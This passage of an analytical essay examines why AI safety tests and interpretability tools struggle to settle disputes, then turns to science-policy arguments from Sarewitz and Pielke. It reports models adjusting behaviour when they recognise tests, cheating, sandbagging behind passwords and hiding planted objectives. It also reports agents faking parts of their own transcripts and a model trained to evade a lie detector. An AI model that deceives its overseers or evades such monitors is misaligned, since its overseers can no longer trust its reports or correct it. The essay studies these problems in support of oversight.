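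A positive result is usually stronger evidence of what a model can do than of what it tends to do. If a model breaks into a network unaided, it can break into that network, however odd the set-up. False alarms occur mainly when the model has already seen the answers. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, Cisco's chief AI scientist suspects this when every model scores 95 percent on the same test.

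### "You didn't try hard enough"

When a test finds no dangerous capability, critics usually object that the testers failed to elicit the model's best performance. Some testers told Axios that they now got days with a new model instead of weeks. They often shared one connection to it with other testing groups and soon reached a usage limit. Harder tests are also expensive. One testing company wanted to include unpublished software flaws, each of which can cost between $50,000 and $100,000.

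Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributed much of this to companies granting access voluntarily, which means testers have to stay on good terms with them. A few days on a restricted connection is little time to rule anything out. A critic can always ask for more testing, because nobody can prove that another month, a better prompt or better tools would not have changed the result.

### Models that recognise a test

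A newer complaint is that an AI model might behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. Weber's bar could not change its behaviour because a physicist was calibrating it.

Models have become better at recognising tests. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so at rates of 1 to 2 percent and later experimental models at about 20 percent. OpenAI found that its models reasoned more about how they would be graded or supervised as training went on, in tests of both capability and behaviour. By December 2026 the company was saying that its newer models could often tell when they were being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

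It is harder to say how much this matters. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which only five of 25 models behaved noticeably differently when they thought they were unobserved, and a finding that models that say they are in a test behave much as they otherwise would. But Hobbhahn described experiments in which suppressing a model's awareness of the test made it misbehave covertly more often, and adding awareness made it do so less often. A good result on a test those models recognized would therefore have made them seem safer than they were.

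In November 2026, OpenAI researchers found a gap in the other direction. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, reports that agents handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles worse in safety tests than in similar situations in real use, with all six models studied. Telling a model what the test was for changed its performance significantly, while telling it only that it was being tested did not. Correct and incorrect explanations of the test's purpose moved performance in opposite directions. A model may therefore fail a safety test partly because it has guessed wrongly what the testers want, which would make it look more dangerous than it is.

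A week later, an informal experiment on an Anthropic model pointed the other way again. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it to cheat, and it cheated in 34 percent of attempts. When the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark, the rate fell to 7 percent. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference (57 percent against 53). The experiment took a couple of days and used only one environment, and peralice called it very tentative. But it suggests that a finding about one model may not hold for the next, even when both come from the same company a short time apart.

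Anthropic's figures leave a similar gap. Its investigators use interpretability tools to look for signs that a model has privately treated a situation as a test and let that shape a real choice. They found strong signs of this in 43 percent of Claude Mythos 5.2's transcripts from an automated audit, compared with 36 percent or less for three other recent models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complained that the company gave little or no estimate of how those choices had changed. The audit makes the model look safer than it is if awareness made it more careful, but may be too harsh if awareness led it to play along with what it took for a game.

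*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), drawing on experiments with 37 openly available models, similarly warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which aspect of awareness the testers measured. Recognising a test, mentioning it and acting on it are separate. Britain's AI Security Institute now measures some of these aspects alongside the behaviour it is testing for. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed four models in a simulated AI company to see whether they would sabotage safety research, and separately examined how well the models could tell the simulation from real use.

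A leading model mentioned being tested so often that an outside evaluator declined to assess whether it was misaligned, according to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026). OpenAI has tried making tests look more like ordinary use. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes taking real conversations, removing identifying details, and having the new model respond to them. This should help with testing everyday behaviour, but it is less useful for dangerous requests, which few ordinary conversations contain.

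For dangerous capabilities, a model's awareness that it is being tested would matter most if the model hid a skill it had. So far, the evidence that models do this without being told to is weaker than the evidence that they recognise tests.

### Two biology trials and their readers

Testers can avoid some of these problems by measuring what people can do with a model instead of questioning the model alone. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026). That score did not show whether the model would help a beginner in a real laboratory.

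Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with some of the usual safety filters switched off. For eight weeks the participants worked alone on five tasks that stood in for the process of making a virus. The researchers registered their main measure in advance, and the people judging the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

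The main measure was completing the three core tasks. Four people with models did so (5.2 percent), as did five without (6.6 percent), which is not a meaningful difference. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks and got further at almost every intermediate step. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62.

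The low success rates made it harder for the trial to detect a difference between the groups. The researchers had planned for about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the model group to finish. So few finished in either group that, as the researchers calculated afterwards, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling.

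In a second study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI, SecureBio and elsewhere had participants solve problems on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four task sets that had an expert comparison group. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, which suggests that the novices were not making full use of the models.

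The two results are compatible, since answering a question about an experiment is easier than carrying it out, but readers could still disagree about what they imply. A reader inclined to be reassured could take the laboratory trial as a sign that benchmarks exaggerate the danger and that the need for hands-on skill still protects the public. Both groups had found YouTube more useful than any single model. A more worried reader could point to the small number of successes, the better progress at intermediate steps and the models' mid-2025 date. Active Site, which ran the trial, acknowledged in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, that the main result was not significant and drew attention to the positive trend.

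Both sides could cite Hong and colleagues, who wrote that benchmarks may overestimate how much models help untrained people and that their own trial may underestimate what more proficient users could achieve. Forty percent of the participants given models never uploaded a picture to one. Hong and colleagues also cautioned against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. Others thought the trial had tested the wrong people, because a trained biologist with a model could do more harm than a beginner.

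SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, challenged the reassuring reading. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argued that lack of laboratory experience is a weak safeguard, since the simplest routes to misuse need only basic skills. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), published in November by researchers at SecureBio and RAND, analysed what the models had told the trial's participants. It found that the models had often given wrong advice and that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. If poor manual skill was the obstacle, it may last for years. If bad advice was the obstacle, it may already be shrinking, though only a new trial with current models could show by how much.

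The Forecasting Research Institute had asked subject experts and people with strong forecasting records to estimate the risk of a human-caused outbreak. Its *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that the range of their estimates narrowed notably after they saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts. How much the trial contributed is unclear, because people often move towards a group's average once they can see it. The forecasters had also agreed to give numbers and revise them, which few politicians do.

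### How much a clean result should change a belief

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability, gives the size of the change. It starts from a person's belief before the test, called the prior, and asks how likely the result would be if the capability were there and if it were not. For a clean result:

*belief afterwards = (prior × chance of a miss) ÷ [(prior × chance of a miss) + (1 − prior) × chance of a clean result when the capability is absent]*

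Suppose someone thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a new model has some dangerous skill. The test finds the skill 60 percent of the time when it is present and never reports it when it is absent. Out of 100 such models, 30 would have the skill, and the test would find it in 18 and miss it in 12. The 70 models without the skill would all pass, so 82 models would pass in total, and 12 of those, about 15 percent, would be dangerous. A clean result should therefore lower the person's estimate from 30 percent to about 15 percent.

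Now suppose the test detects the skill only 20 percent of the time. It catches six of the 30 dangerous models and misses 24, so 24 of the 94 clean results, or about 26 percent, belong to dangerous models. That is only slightly below the original 30 percent. To an outsider, the test and its clean result look the same as before, and the only difference is how often the test detects the skill.

| Belief before the test | After a clean result, if the test finds the skill 60% of the time | After a clean result, if it finds the skill 20% of the time |
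|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 4% |
| 30% | 15% | 26% |
| 80% | 62% | 76% |

Two people who begin at 5 and 80 percent will therefore still be far apart after a clean result, even if they agree that the test is fairly good, and neither is being unreasonable. They may also disagree about the test, in which case the argument shifts to the test and away from the model. Someone who wants to keep believing in the danger has a reason to argue that the detection rate is low, while someone who wants to dismiss the danger has a reason to argue that the rate is high.

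The laboratory trial is a rare case in which researchers published something like a detection rate. Suppose someone initially saw a 30 percent chance that the true effect was a doubling of the odds. The trial had a 36 percent chance of detecting an effect that size, so a failure to detect it would lower that belief only to about 22 percent. The trial had a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling, so the same initial belief in a tripling would fall to about 10 percent. These figures are rough because they ignore false alarms and treat the trial as a simple pass or fail. Still, they illustrate why the same result can be fairly good evidence against a large effect and poor evidence against a moderate one.

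Repeating a weak test helps only if the repeats fail for different reasons. Five clean results from independent tests, each with a 20 percent detection rate, would lower the same person's estimate that the model has the skill from 30 percent to about 12 percent. If all five missed the skill because every team had the same restricted access, the four extra tests would add almost nothing. Weber could make a version of this complaint when he found separate faults in six experiments, but it was much harder to defend once calibration showed that his rivals' bar detectors were sensitive enough.

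Calling a positive result contrived amounts to saying that the test raises false alarms, and the same arithmetic applies. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a model is dangerous, and the test detects 60 percent of dangerous models. If the test never raises false alarms, a positive result makes that person certain. If one harmless model in ten also tests positive, their belief rises only to 72 percent, and if four in ten do, to 39 percent. The control conditions that Summerfield and colleagues asked for would in effect measure this false alarm rate.

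Testers could estimate both rates with known-answer tests. Organisers might train one model to hide a skill unless the user types a password, leave another without the skill, and give both to testers who don't know which is which. Researchers have already run similar trials with hidden objectives. Collins's point about calibration applies here too, because a deliberately hidden skill may be easier or harder to find than one that testers have missed by accident. A critic could still object on those grounds but would have to explain how the planted skill differs from a natural one, and other researchers could then test that explanation.

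## Can looking inside a model end the argument?

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, and its written account of its own reasoning can be wrong. Interpretability researchers hope to avoid both problems by measuring what a model computes while it answers. If they could show that a model represented an answer as false while giving it, a sceptic would find it much harder to blame the wording of the test.

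Nobody had evidence from inside the models involved in the Hugging Face attack. In *Unread, Not Unreadable*, Henry (2026) searched the outside investigators' 91 pages for the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" and found none of them. The investigators worked mainly from what the agents had written, although the agents had researched ways to fake or delete their own transcripts. In about 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, the agents had succeeded in faking small parts.

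### How a deception probe works

A language model breaks text into small pieces called tokens. At each layer of the network it represents every token as a long list of numbers, known as activations. A probe is a small program that turns those numbers into a score. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, describe how to build a well-known deception probe that came from the safety organisation Apollo Research:

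1. Researchers prepare examples in which the model states facts, some with an instruction to be honest and some with an instruction to deceive.
2. They run the examples through the model and record the activations at one layer.
3. They fit a weight for each number in the list, so that the weighted sum comes out high for the deceptive examples and low for the honest ones.
4. They run the probe on ordinary, harmless conversations and set an alarm threshold that only 1 percent of them exceed.
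5. To read a new reply, they average the score over its tokens and compare the average with the threshold.

Each token's score is the sum of its activations, each multiplied by a fitted weight. Cooney and colleagues, who work at Britain's AI Security Institute, also built a version that first asks the model whether it lied in its last message. This version scores the activations at the word "yes" or "no", so it can flag a lie even when the model's answer is "no".

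Either way, the output is a single number. What connects that number with deception is the set of examples in step 1.

### Turning activations into sentences

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a newer kind of tool, which produces text. The method uses three copies of the same model. The first is the model under study. The second receives one of the first copy's activations and writes a description of it. The third tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the second and third copies when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, on the theory that a good description should contain enough information to recover the activation.

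Anthropic used the tool to look for unspoken suspicions of being tested. In a test of whether Claude would do something destructive while coding, such as deleting important files, the tool's descriptions showed signs of suspicion 16 percent of the time, though Claude never mentioned any. The figure was 26 percent on a popular coding benchmark and under 1 percent in real conversations. The low figure for real conversations is reassuring because it shows that the tool doesn't find suspicion everywhere. But the tool could still be responding to text that looks artificial, which is slightly different from detecting a belief that someone is running a test.

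The descriptions can be wrong. One wrongly stated that a text contained the phrase "Wearing my white jacket". Anyone can catch that sort of error by reading the text, but a false statement about the model's reasoning is much harder to catch. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) acknowledges that the training does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for recurring themes instead of relying on single statements, and try to confirm what they find by other methods.

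### What is the probe picking up?

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, showed how easily a probe can learn the wrong thing. They rebuilt an existing probe for telling true statements from false ones, using one of Meta's early models. It classified scientific statements correctly 81 to 83 percent of the time, depending on the layer. When they negated the sentences, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37 and 41 percent, worse than chance. Training the probe on other negated sentences as well raised accuracy only to between 53 and 60 percent.

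The probe had apparently learned something that correlated with truth in the training examples but not elsewhere. Levinstein and Herrmann listed candidates, such as "true and commonly believed" or "true and written in the style of Wikipedia". More examples could rule out some of these but probably not all, because researchers can only label statements they are sure are true or false, and they want to use the probe on statements they are unsure about.

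Those were early methods on a model that is now very old. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) reported probes that distinguished deceptive arguments from honest ones with more than 90 percent accuracy. The Apollo probe's developers had reported that it caught at least 96 percent of deceptive replies, with a false alarm rate of 1 percent. Cooney and colleagues repeated that work, found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold, and got 73 percent after correcting it.

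More importantly, the researchers found that detection depended on the kind of lie. When they told 31 models to lie, detection was generally better on the more capable ones. They then trained 13 models to have a secret and deny it. One acted on the belief that its user was a woman, using feminine endings when it translated the user's words into French, but said it didn't know the user's gender. On these 13 models, the Apollo probe's balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on lies and on honest replies) fell from 85 percent to 52 percent, where guessing would score 50. The new "did you lie?" probe fell from 81 percent to 65. An AI judge that read the models' written reasoning scored 82 percent, partly because the researchers had kept only cases in which the reasoning revealed the secret.

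Testing a lie detector requires models that are really lying, meaning that they make a false statement while believing it to be false. A model trained to say that the sky is green might believe it, or might produce the words as a reflex. Cooney and colleagues looked at seven families of models from earlier research and found little evidence that they held the beliefs they were supposedly hiding. When a detector found no lie in such a model, it may have been right. But showing what a model believes is itself a kind of lie detection, so researchers need a working lie detector to check whether a lie detector works. This resembles the circularity Collins described among physicists looking for gravitational waves.

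Suppose a probe's alarm goes off during a real conversation. Several things would have to be true before anyone could say that the model was deceiving its user:

- The signal has to mean the same thing in this conversation as it did in the training examples.
- The model has to use whatever the probe has found. Activations can contain information that plays no part in the answer.
- The false statement has to be an attempt to mislead. A model that plays a liar in a story on request may produce a similar signal.

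A probe that detects no lies also doesn't rule out deception, because a speaker can mislead people without saying anything false. Berger (2026) found in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* that some models do this reliably, and a probe that looks for false statements may miss it.

Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The weak hope is that the detectors will be one useful tool among many in an audit. The strong hope is that they will show what a model believes, with at least 95 percent confidence in a statement such as "this model does not believe it has that goal". Even that would not rule out the goal, because, as the paper notes, a model could probably have a goal without being aware of it. Cooney and colleagues think the weak hope is still plausible but the strong one is well beyond current methods. Settling a political dispute would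 require something closer to the strong one.

### Hunting for a planted secret

Auditors could instead use internal evidence alongside other evidence. In 2025 Anthropic tested this approach on a model whose hidden objective it already knew. Its researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to do whatever it believed the automated graders used in training would reward, including things they rewarded by mistake, and then trained it to conceal this objective. The model had dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, four teams who did not know the objective investigated the model. Three had access to its weights and samples of its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only converse with the model and did not find it.

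The three teams' success doesn't show how much looking inside helped, because they had both the weights and the training data, while the fourth team had neither, and the data may have mattered more. Anthropic later wrote that the interpretability tools had worked by helping auditors trace the odd behaviour back to the data. In 2026 it gave the same problem to automated auditors without the data. Those with the text-producing tool found the objective 12 to 15 percent of the time, and those with other tools less than 3 percent. That is a real improvement, but failing to find a hidden objective would still be weak evidence that a model doesn't have one. Someone who thinks there is a 30 percent chance of a hidden objective should lower that estimate only to about 27 percent if an auditor with a 15 percent success rate finds nothing.

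Four teams and one model are also too few to estimate an error rate. People can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer, and some auditors are better than others, as *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* points out. Automated auditors can repeat it many times. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country, and had an AI investigator examine each one 16 times with each set of tools. The investigator could make ten guesses per attempt. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded 35.5 percent of the time. The best tool, a second AI that wrote varied opening passages for the model to continue, raised this to 58 percent without looking inside the model.

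Tools that read or altered the activations helped with some models but had no effect or did harm with others. Sometimes a tool found the right clue, but the investigator ignored it, lost it among irrelevant ones or failed to interpret it. The investigator was a fairly small model, so a more capable one might make better use of the same clues.

Success also depended on how the researchers had planted the secret. Models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it were easier to catch than models that had learned it from examples. *How to train your model organism* (2026), which planted biases in medical models, found that auditors did much better with models that were more likely to state their bias. An error rate measured on planted secrets therefore depends partly on how they were planted, and nobody knows which method, if any, resembles the way a real hidden objective would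 arise.

The 2025 trial included no harmless models, so it could not measure how often investigators wrongly flag one. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* describes a trial that did include them. One team prepared five models, of which three were harmless and two performed below their ability unless the prompt contained a password. The organisers also gave some of the models distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. The investigating team could not reliably tell which models were underperforming. Anthropic has since run a blind trial with two ordinary models and three trained to sabotage the company, though it did not train those three to hide what they were doing.

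### What Anthropic's team said in December 2026

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December that Anthropic's interpretability team had changed direction. The team had mainly aimed to understand neural networks fully by taking them apart and explaining how the parts work together, but a complete account has proved difficult. It now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months. The team has found it easier to translate activations into text. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that do this, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

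Lindsey considers looking inside models urgent partly because the alternative, reading their written reasoning, is becoming less effective. That method did best in Cooney and colleagues' trial, but Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

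Henry's *Whatever the Odds* (2026) quotes Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, as optimistic that the field's tools can "*demonstrate* misalignment, but failure to do so tells us little". So for now, the tools are more useful for proving a danger than for ruling one out.

Even a positive finding is most persuasive when it leads to something people can check without trusting the tool. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and the text-producing tool helped researchers find the training data responsible. Once they had the data, they hardly had to rely on the description that had led them to it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) used individual neurons to study methods that are supposed to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, and found that most of the methods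 tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A sceptic who doubts the evidence from neurons can try to get the knowledge back out of the model.

### Lie detectors in court

American judges have been dealing with a similar problem for a century. The blood-pressure test that the court rejected in *Frye* was a forerunner of the polygraph, which records responses such as pulse, breathing and sweating. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) concluded that polygraph tests about a specific incident could tell lies from truth "well above chance, though well below perfection", at least when the people tested had not been trained to beat them. It found that no bodily response the machine measures is unique to deception. It also argued that laboratory studies overstated the polygraph's accuracy, because volunteers lying about a mock crime had little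 to lose.

The Council was most worried about screening, where very few of the people tested have done anything wrong. A polygraph test strict enough to catch most spies in a government laboratory would also flag hundreds of innocent employees, and perhaps thousands, for each spy it caught. Probes have the same difficulty. If 100 of a million replies were deceptive, the Apollo probe's corrected figures imply that it would catch about 73 of them and also flag about 10,000 honest replies, so roughly one alarm in 140 would be real.

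Brain scans measure something closer to thought, but they did no better in court. Lorne Semrau owned two companies that provided psychiatric care in nursing homes, and prosecutors charged him with healthcare fraud. He wanted to show the jury a scan indicating that he was truthful when he denied intending to cheat. Steven Laken, the expert who ran the scan, estimated from laboratory studies that his method was 86 to 97 percent accurate, according to Quimbee's *United States v. Semrau*. The trial court excluded the evidence, and the Sixth Circuit agreed in *United States v. Lorne Semrau* (2012).

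The judges' main objection was that the method had no known error rate outside the laboratory. Researchers had published tests of it, but their subjects were mostly volunteers told to lie, not defendants facing prison, and scientists had not generally accepted it for use on such defendants. Laken could also say only that Semrau had been truthful overall, not whether any particular answer was true. And Semrau had arranged the scans without telling the prosecutors, so he would have lost nothing by failing. *More on Semrau* (2012) notes that the court recognised that a single accuracy figure is not enough, because missing a liar and accusing an honest person are different errors.

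Most of these objections apply to deception probes. Researchers have usually tested them on models that lied on instruction, and the fall from 85 percent to 52 shows how much results can change when the lie arises differently. A company that tests its own model in private can also withhold a bad result.

But a model is much easier to study than a defendant. Two opposing teams could each examine an identical copy of a model, which was impossible with Semrau's brain. They could ask it the same question a thousand times and change one word at a time. They could also weaken the signal that a probe had found and see whether the model's answers changed, which would help to show whether the model was using that signal. And they could train some models to lie and count how many of them the probe missed. That would give an error rate, though only for models that had been trained to lie.

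Someone who can alter a model can also use that power to defeat the probe. The National Research Council worried that spies might learn to control their bodily responses, but a developer could go further and retrain the model itself. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) reports training a model that evaded the paper's own detector, and recommends using the detector only alongside other checks. A developer might also defeat a detector by accident, if it kept retraining a model until the detector stopped raising alarms.

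Outsiders also need a copy of the model to examine. The investigators of the July attack had no access to the research model behind most of it.

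## What would people still disagree about if they accepted the results?

Even if the tests were fair, the tools for looking inside models worked, and everyone accepted the results, some disagreement would remain. The dispute over genetically modified food gives an idea of how much. In surveys from around 2000, majorities in many European countries said they would not buy it even if they knew it was safe, environmentally friendly and cheaper than the alternative. They were suspicious of the multinational companies that sold it and worried about European farming and landscapes. But under World Trade Organization rules, a government could restrict trade in it only on the basis of a scientific risk assessment, so opponents had to present their objections as concerns about risk.

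Daniel Sarewitz, who studies science policy, uses these surveys in *How science makes environmental controversies worse* (2004) as part of a broader argument that research often worsens the political disputes it was supposed to settle. He attributes this to the complexity of nature, which lets good research support several political positions at once, rather than to bias or poor work.

### Counting votes in Florida

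His opening example, the American presidential election of 2000, involves almost no science. The result depended on Florida, where the first full count separated George W. Bush and Al Gore by about 1,800 votes out of almost six million. Few political questions are as plainly factual as how many votes each man received. But more than 175,000 ballots went uncounted because they seemed to show no vote for president, or more than one. The state eventually certified Bush as the winner by 537 votes.

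Sarewitz imagines giving the problem to a team of neutral experts. Statisticians would estimate how often each type of voting machine failed, psychologists would study confusing ballot layouts, and materials scientists might work out why some voters had not fully punched out the small piece of card called a chad. The team would still need a rule for what counts as a vote, and whether to record what voters meant or what they marked is not a technical question. Different rules would help different candidates, so each party would start looking into the experts' politics. An unofficial recount sponsored by the Miami Herald found that either candidate could have won, depending on the rule.

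The Supreme Court ended the dispute after 36 days by overturning a ruling that would have allowed more recounts. Sarewitz thinks this procedural closure worked because people accepted the process, even though they never agreed on the true count. He may overstate how widely they accepted it, since the Court split five to four and many Democrats thought it had acted politically. He also points out that the result was temporary, because voters could choose again four years later. Some decisions about AI can't be reversed in this way, such as releasing a model for anyone to download, because nobody can recall it afterward.

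### How good research can prolong a dispute

Sarewitz calls it an "excess of objectivity" when there are enough sound facts to support every side. One argument for cutting greenhouse gas emissions is that they warm the planet and warming makes extreme weather worse, so cutting them would reduce the damage. When he was writing, there was respectable research for and against each step. Specialists in natural disasters had also found that losses were rising mainly because more people and property were in the path of storms. One reader might conclude that governments should cut emissions and another that they should stop building on the coast, without either misreporting a study.

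The two sides may prefer different kinds of study. According to Issues in Science and Technology, supporters of genetically modified crops tend to cite surveys of farmers, which describe real conditions but often have weak methods. Opponents cite controlled experiments, which are more rigorous but may not reveal much about ordinary farms.

Scientific training may also influence what people notice. In 2001 the ecologist Ignacio Chapela and his student David Quist reported that genes from modified corn had spread into native Mexican varieties. Wayne Parrott, who engineers crops, thought their laboratory technique was so poor that the paper was worthless. Allison Snow, who studies how genes move between plants in the wild, agreed that half of the paper was weak but thought the finding that the genes had spread was well supported. Parrott and Snow agreed about the flaws in the method but disagreed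 about how much they mattered. Sarewitz calls a scientist's discipline a kind of inescapable conflict of interest. A few cases can't establish that, and he leaves open which way the influence runs, since people who worry about ecosystems may be more likely to become ecologists.

His most surprising claim is that research can increase uncertainty. In the early 1980s hydrologists estimated that 4 to 10 millimetres of water a year seeped through the rock at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, where the Department of Energy wanted to bury nuclear waste. Further studies lowered the estimate to between 0.1 and 1 millimetre, and for more than a decade the site looked dry enough to be safe. Then outside reviewers pushed the department to dig a tunnel. Water 300 metres down contained traces of atmospheric nuclear tests, so it had seeped down from the surface in less than 50 years. Seven outside experts then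 put the likely rate between 1 and 30 millimetres. The government still decided in 2002 to apply for a licence.

Sarewitz argues that when a question matters little politically, a small group can agree on a confident answer, but when it matters more, other institutions and disciplines join in and the range of estimates widens. At Yucca Mountain, the wider range was an improvement, because the narrow one had probably been wrong. Research can also eventually reduce uncertainty. Sarewitz noted that the official estimate of how much the planet would warm if carbon dioxide doubled had stayed at 1.5 to 4.5°C for more than two decades. In 2021 the UN's climate panel narrowed it to 2.5 to 4°C, and American politicians kept fighting about climate policy. His argument is therefore more convincing as a warning that less uncertainty may not bring agreement than as a prediction that uncertainty will grow.

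His remedy was to argue about values first. When a dispute became deadlocked, scientific debate might pause for a "quiet period", and anyone who still made a scientific claim in public would have to declare their values and interests. Once people had agreed on some goals, scientists could help reach them.

### An objection to the quiet period

Lövbrand and Öberg (2005), in *Comment on "How science makes environmental controversies worse"*, accepted most of Sarewitz's explanation but thought his solution contradicted it. If values influence what scientists study and which methods they trust, people cannot set the science aside until they have settled the values. Asking them to do so restores the line between facts and values that Sarewitz had shown to be blurred. Lövbrand and Öberg wanted scientists to discuss openly how provisional their advice is and how much it depends on its social setting.

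Sarewitz and Roger Pielke, a political scientist whose work the comment had also criticised, replied in *Response to Lövbrand and Öberg* (2005). They agreed that nobody can separate facts and values cleanly, but doubted that discussing this would help. They argued that most scientists have neither the time nor the incentive for such discussions, and that opponents who came to share a philosophy of knowledge would still want different things. In their view, political disputes move forward when one side gains enough power to impose its choice, or when somebody finds an option that both sides prefer to continued conflict.

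The reply makes a good point about politics but doesn't answer the logical objection. A quiet period would also have a practical drawback for AI, because companies release new models every few months. If a society spent a year discussing its values before returning to the evidence, that evidence would be about models that few people still used.

### A tornado and a vote on abortion

Better information can help resolve some disputes, unlike the one over genetically modified food. *Values*, a chapter of Pielke's *The Honest Broker* (2007), uses a thought experiment to distinguish the two kinds. In the retelling by American Scientist (2008), fifty people in an auditorium hear someone shout that a tornado is coming and have to decide whether to shelter in the basement. They all want to survive, so they need to know where the tornado is, how fast it is moving and how strong it is. With good enough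 answers, they will probably agree on what to do.

The same fifty people then have to decide whether their community should permit abortion. More information will not lead them to agree, because they want different things. Such people tend to use facts to defend a position they already hold. According to The New Atlantis' *Devaluing Science*, Pielke thinks science can sometimes identify the best policy when there are only a few options and people broadly share values.

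Even the tornado case involves a choice about values. Pannell Discussions' *Tornado politics and abortion politics* (2007) describes a version in which people choose between a fairly safe basement and a purpose-built shelter. The shelter is completely safe, but a tornado would probably kill anyone caught on the way there. Two people with the same forecast might choose differently because one is more willing to take risks.

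Some parts of the AI dispute resemble the tornado. Trump, OpenAI and the Senate should all want the right answer about whether an agent can get out of its test environment, or whether a repair has fixed the flaw that let it out. Other parts are closer to the abortion debate, such as how much power a government should have over a private company, or whether anyone should build a machine more capable than people even if it were safe.

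Pielke contrasts disputes in which people share values and uncertainty is low with disputes in which values conflict and uncertainty is high. The argument about AI catastrophe fits neither case well, because nearly everyone wants to avoid extinction but the uncertainty is enormous.

A review of the book in American Scientist objected that knowledge and technology can move an issue from one kind of politics to the other. For example, a new way of reprogramming ordinary cells might defuse the argument over stem cells taken from embryos. The review also argued that experts sometimes help by narrowing the options. In 1984 a British commission proposed allowing research on embryos only up to 14 days. Biology helped people with different moral views accept a common limit, though it did not dictate the number.

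### What ended the ozone dispute?

The rescue of the ozone layer is the most obvious counterexample to Sarewitz's argument. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would rise into the stratosphere and release chlorine. The chlorine would destroy ozone, which protects life from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported severe seasonal ozone losses over Antarctica. Two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs, and in 1990 they agreed to phase the gases out.

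Sarewitz argues in a footnote that this problem was scientifically easier than most because one family of chemicals caused most of the damage. Governments were also willing to act before researchers had resolved the main questions, and DuPont, the largest manufacturer, invented alternatives that gave industry a reason to support a phase-out. In *Pielke's Perspective*, a collection of his columns, Pielke (2015) likewise treats the substitutes as a new option that broke a stalemate.

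The dates partly support them. DuPont endorsed international limits in 1986, and governments signed the protocol before scientists had published the measurements linking Antarctic ozone loss to chlorine. But the evidence had more influence than the footnote suggests. In early March 1988, DuPont's chairman was still telling senators that the science did not justify drastic cuts. Later that month, an international panel reported that ozone was also thinning over the northern hemisphere, and within two weeks DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

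Evidence also helped to produce the substitutes, because it gave governments a reason to threaten limits. DuPont had cut back its search for substitutes in the early 1980s, when regulation looked unlikely, and resumed it when limits looked likely again. The substitutes then made limits bearable, since spray cans could use cheap alternatives almost immediately. The new refrigerants cost more, but they were such a small part of a refrigerator's price that few customers would have noticed.

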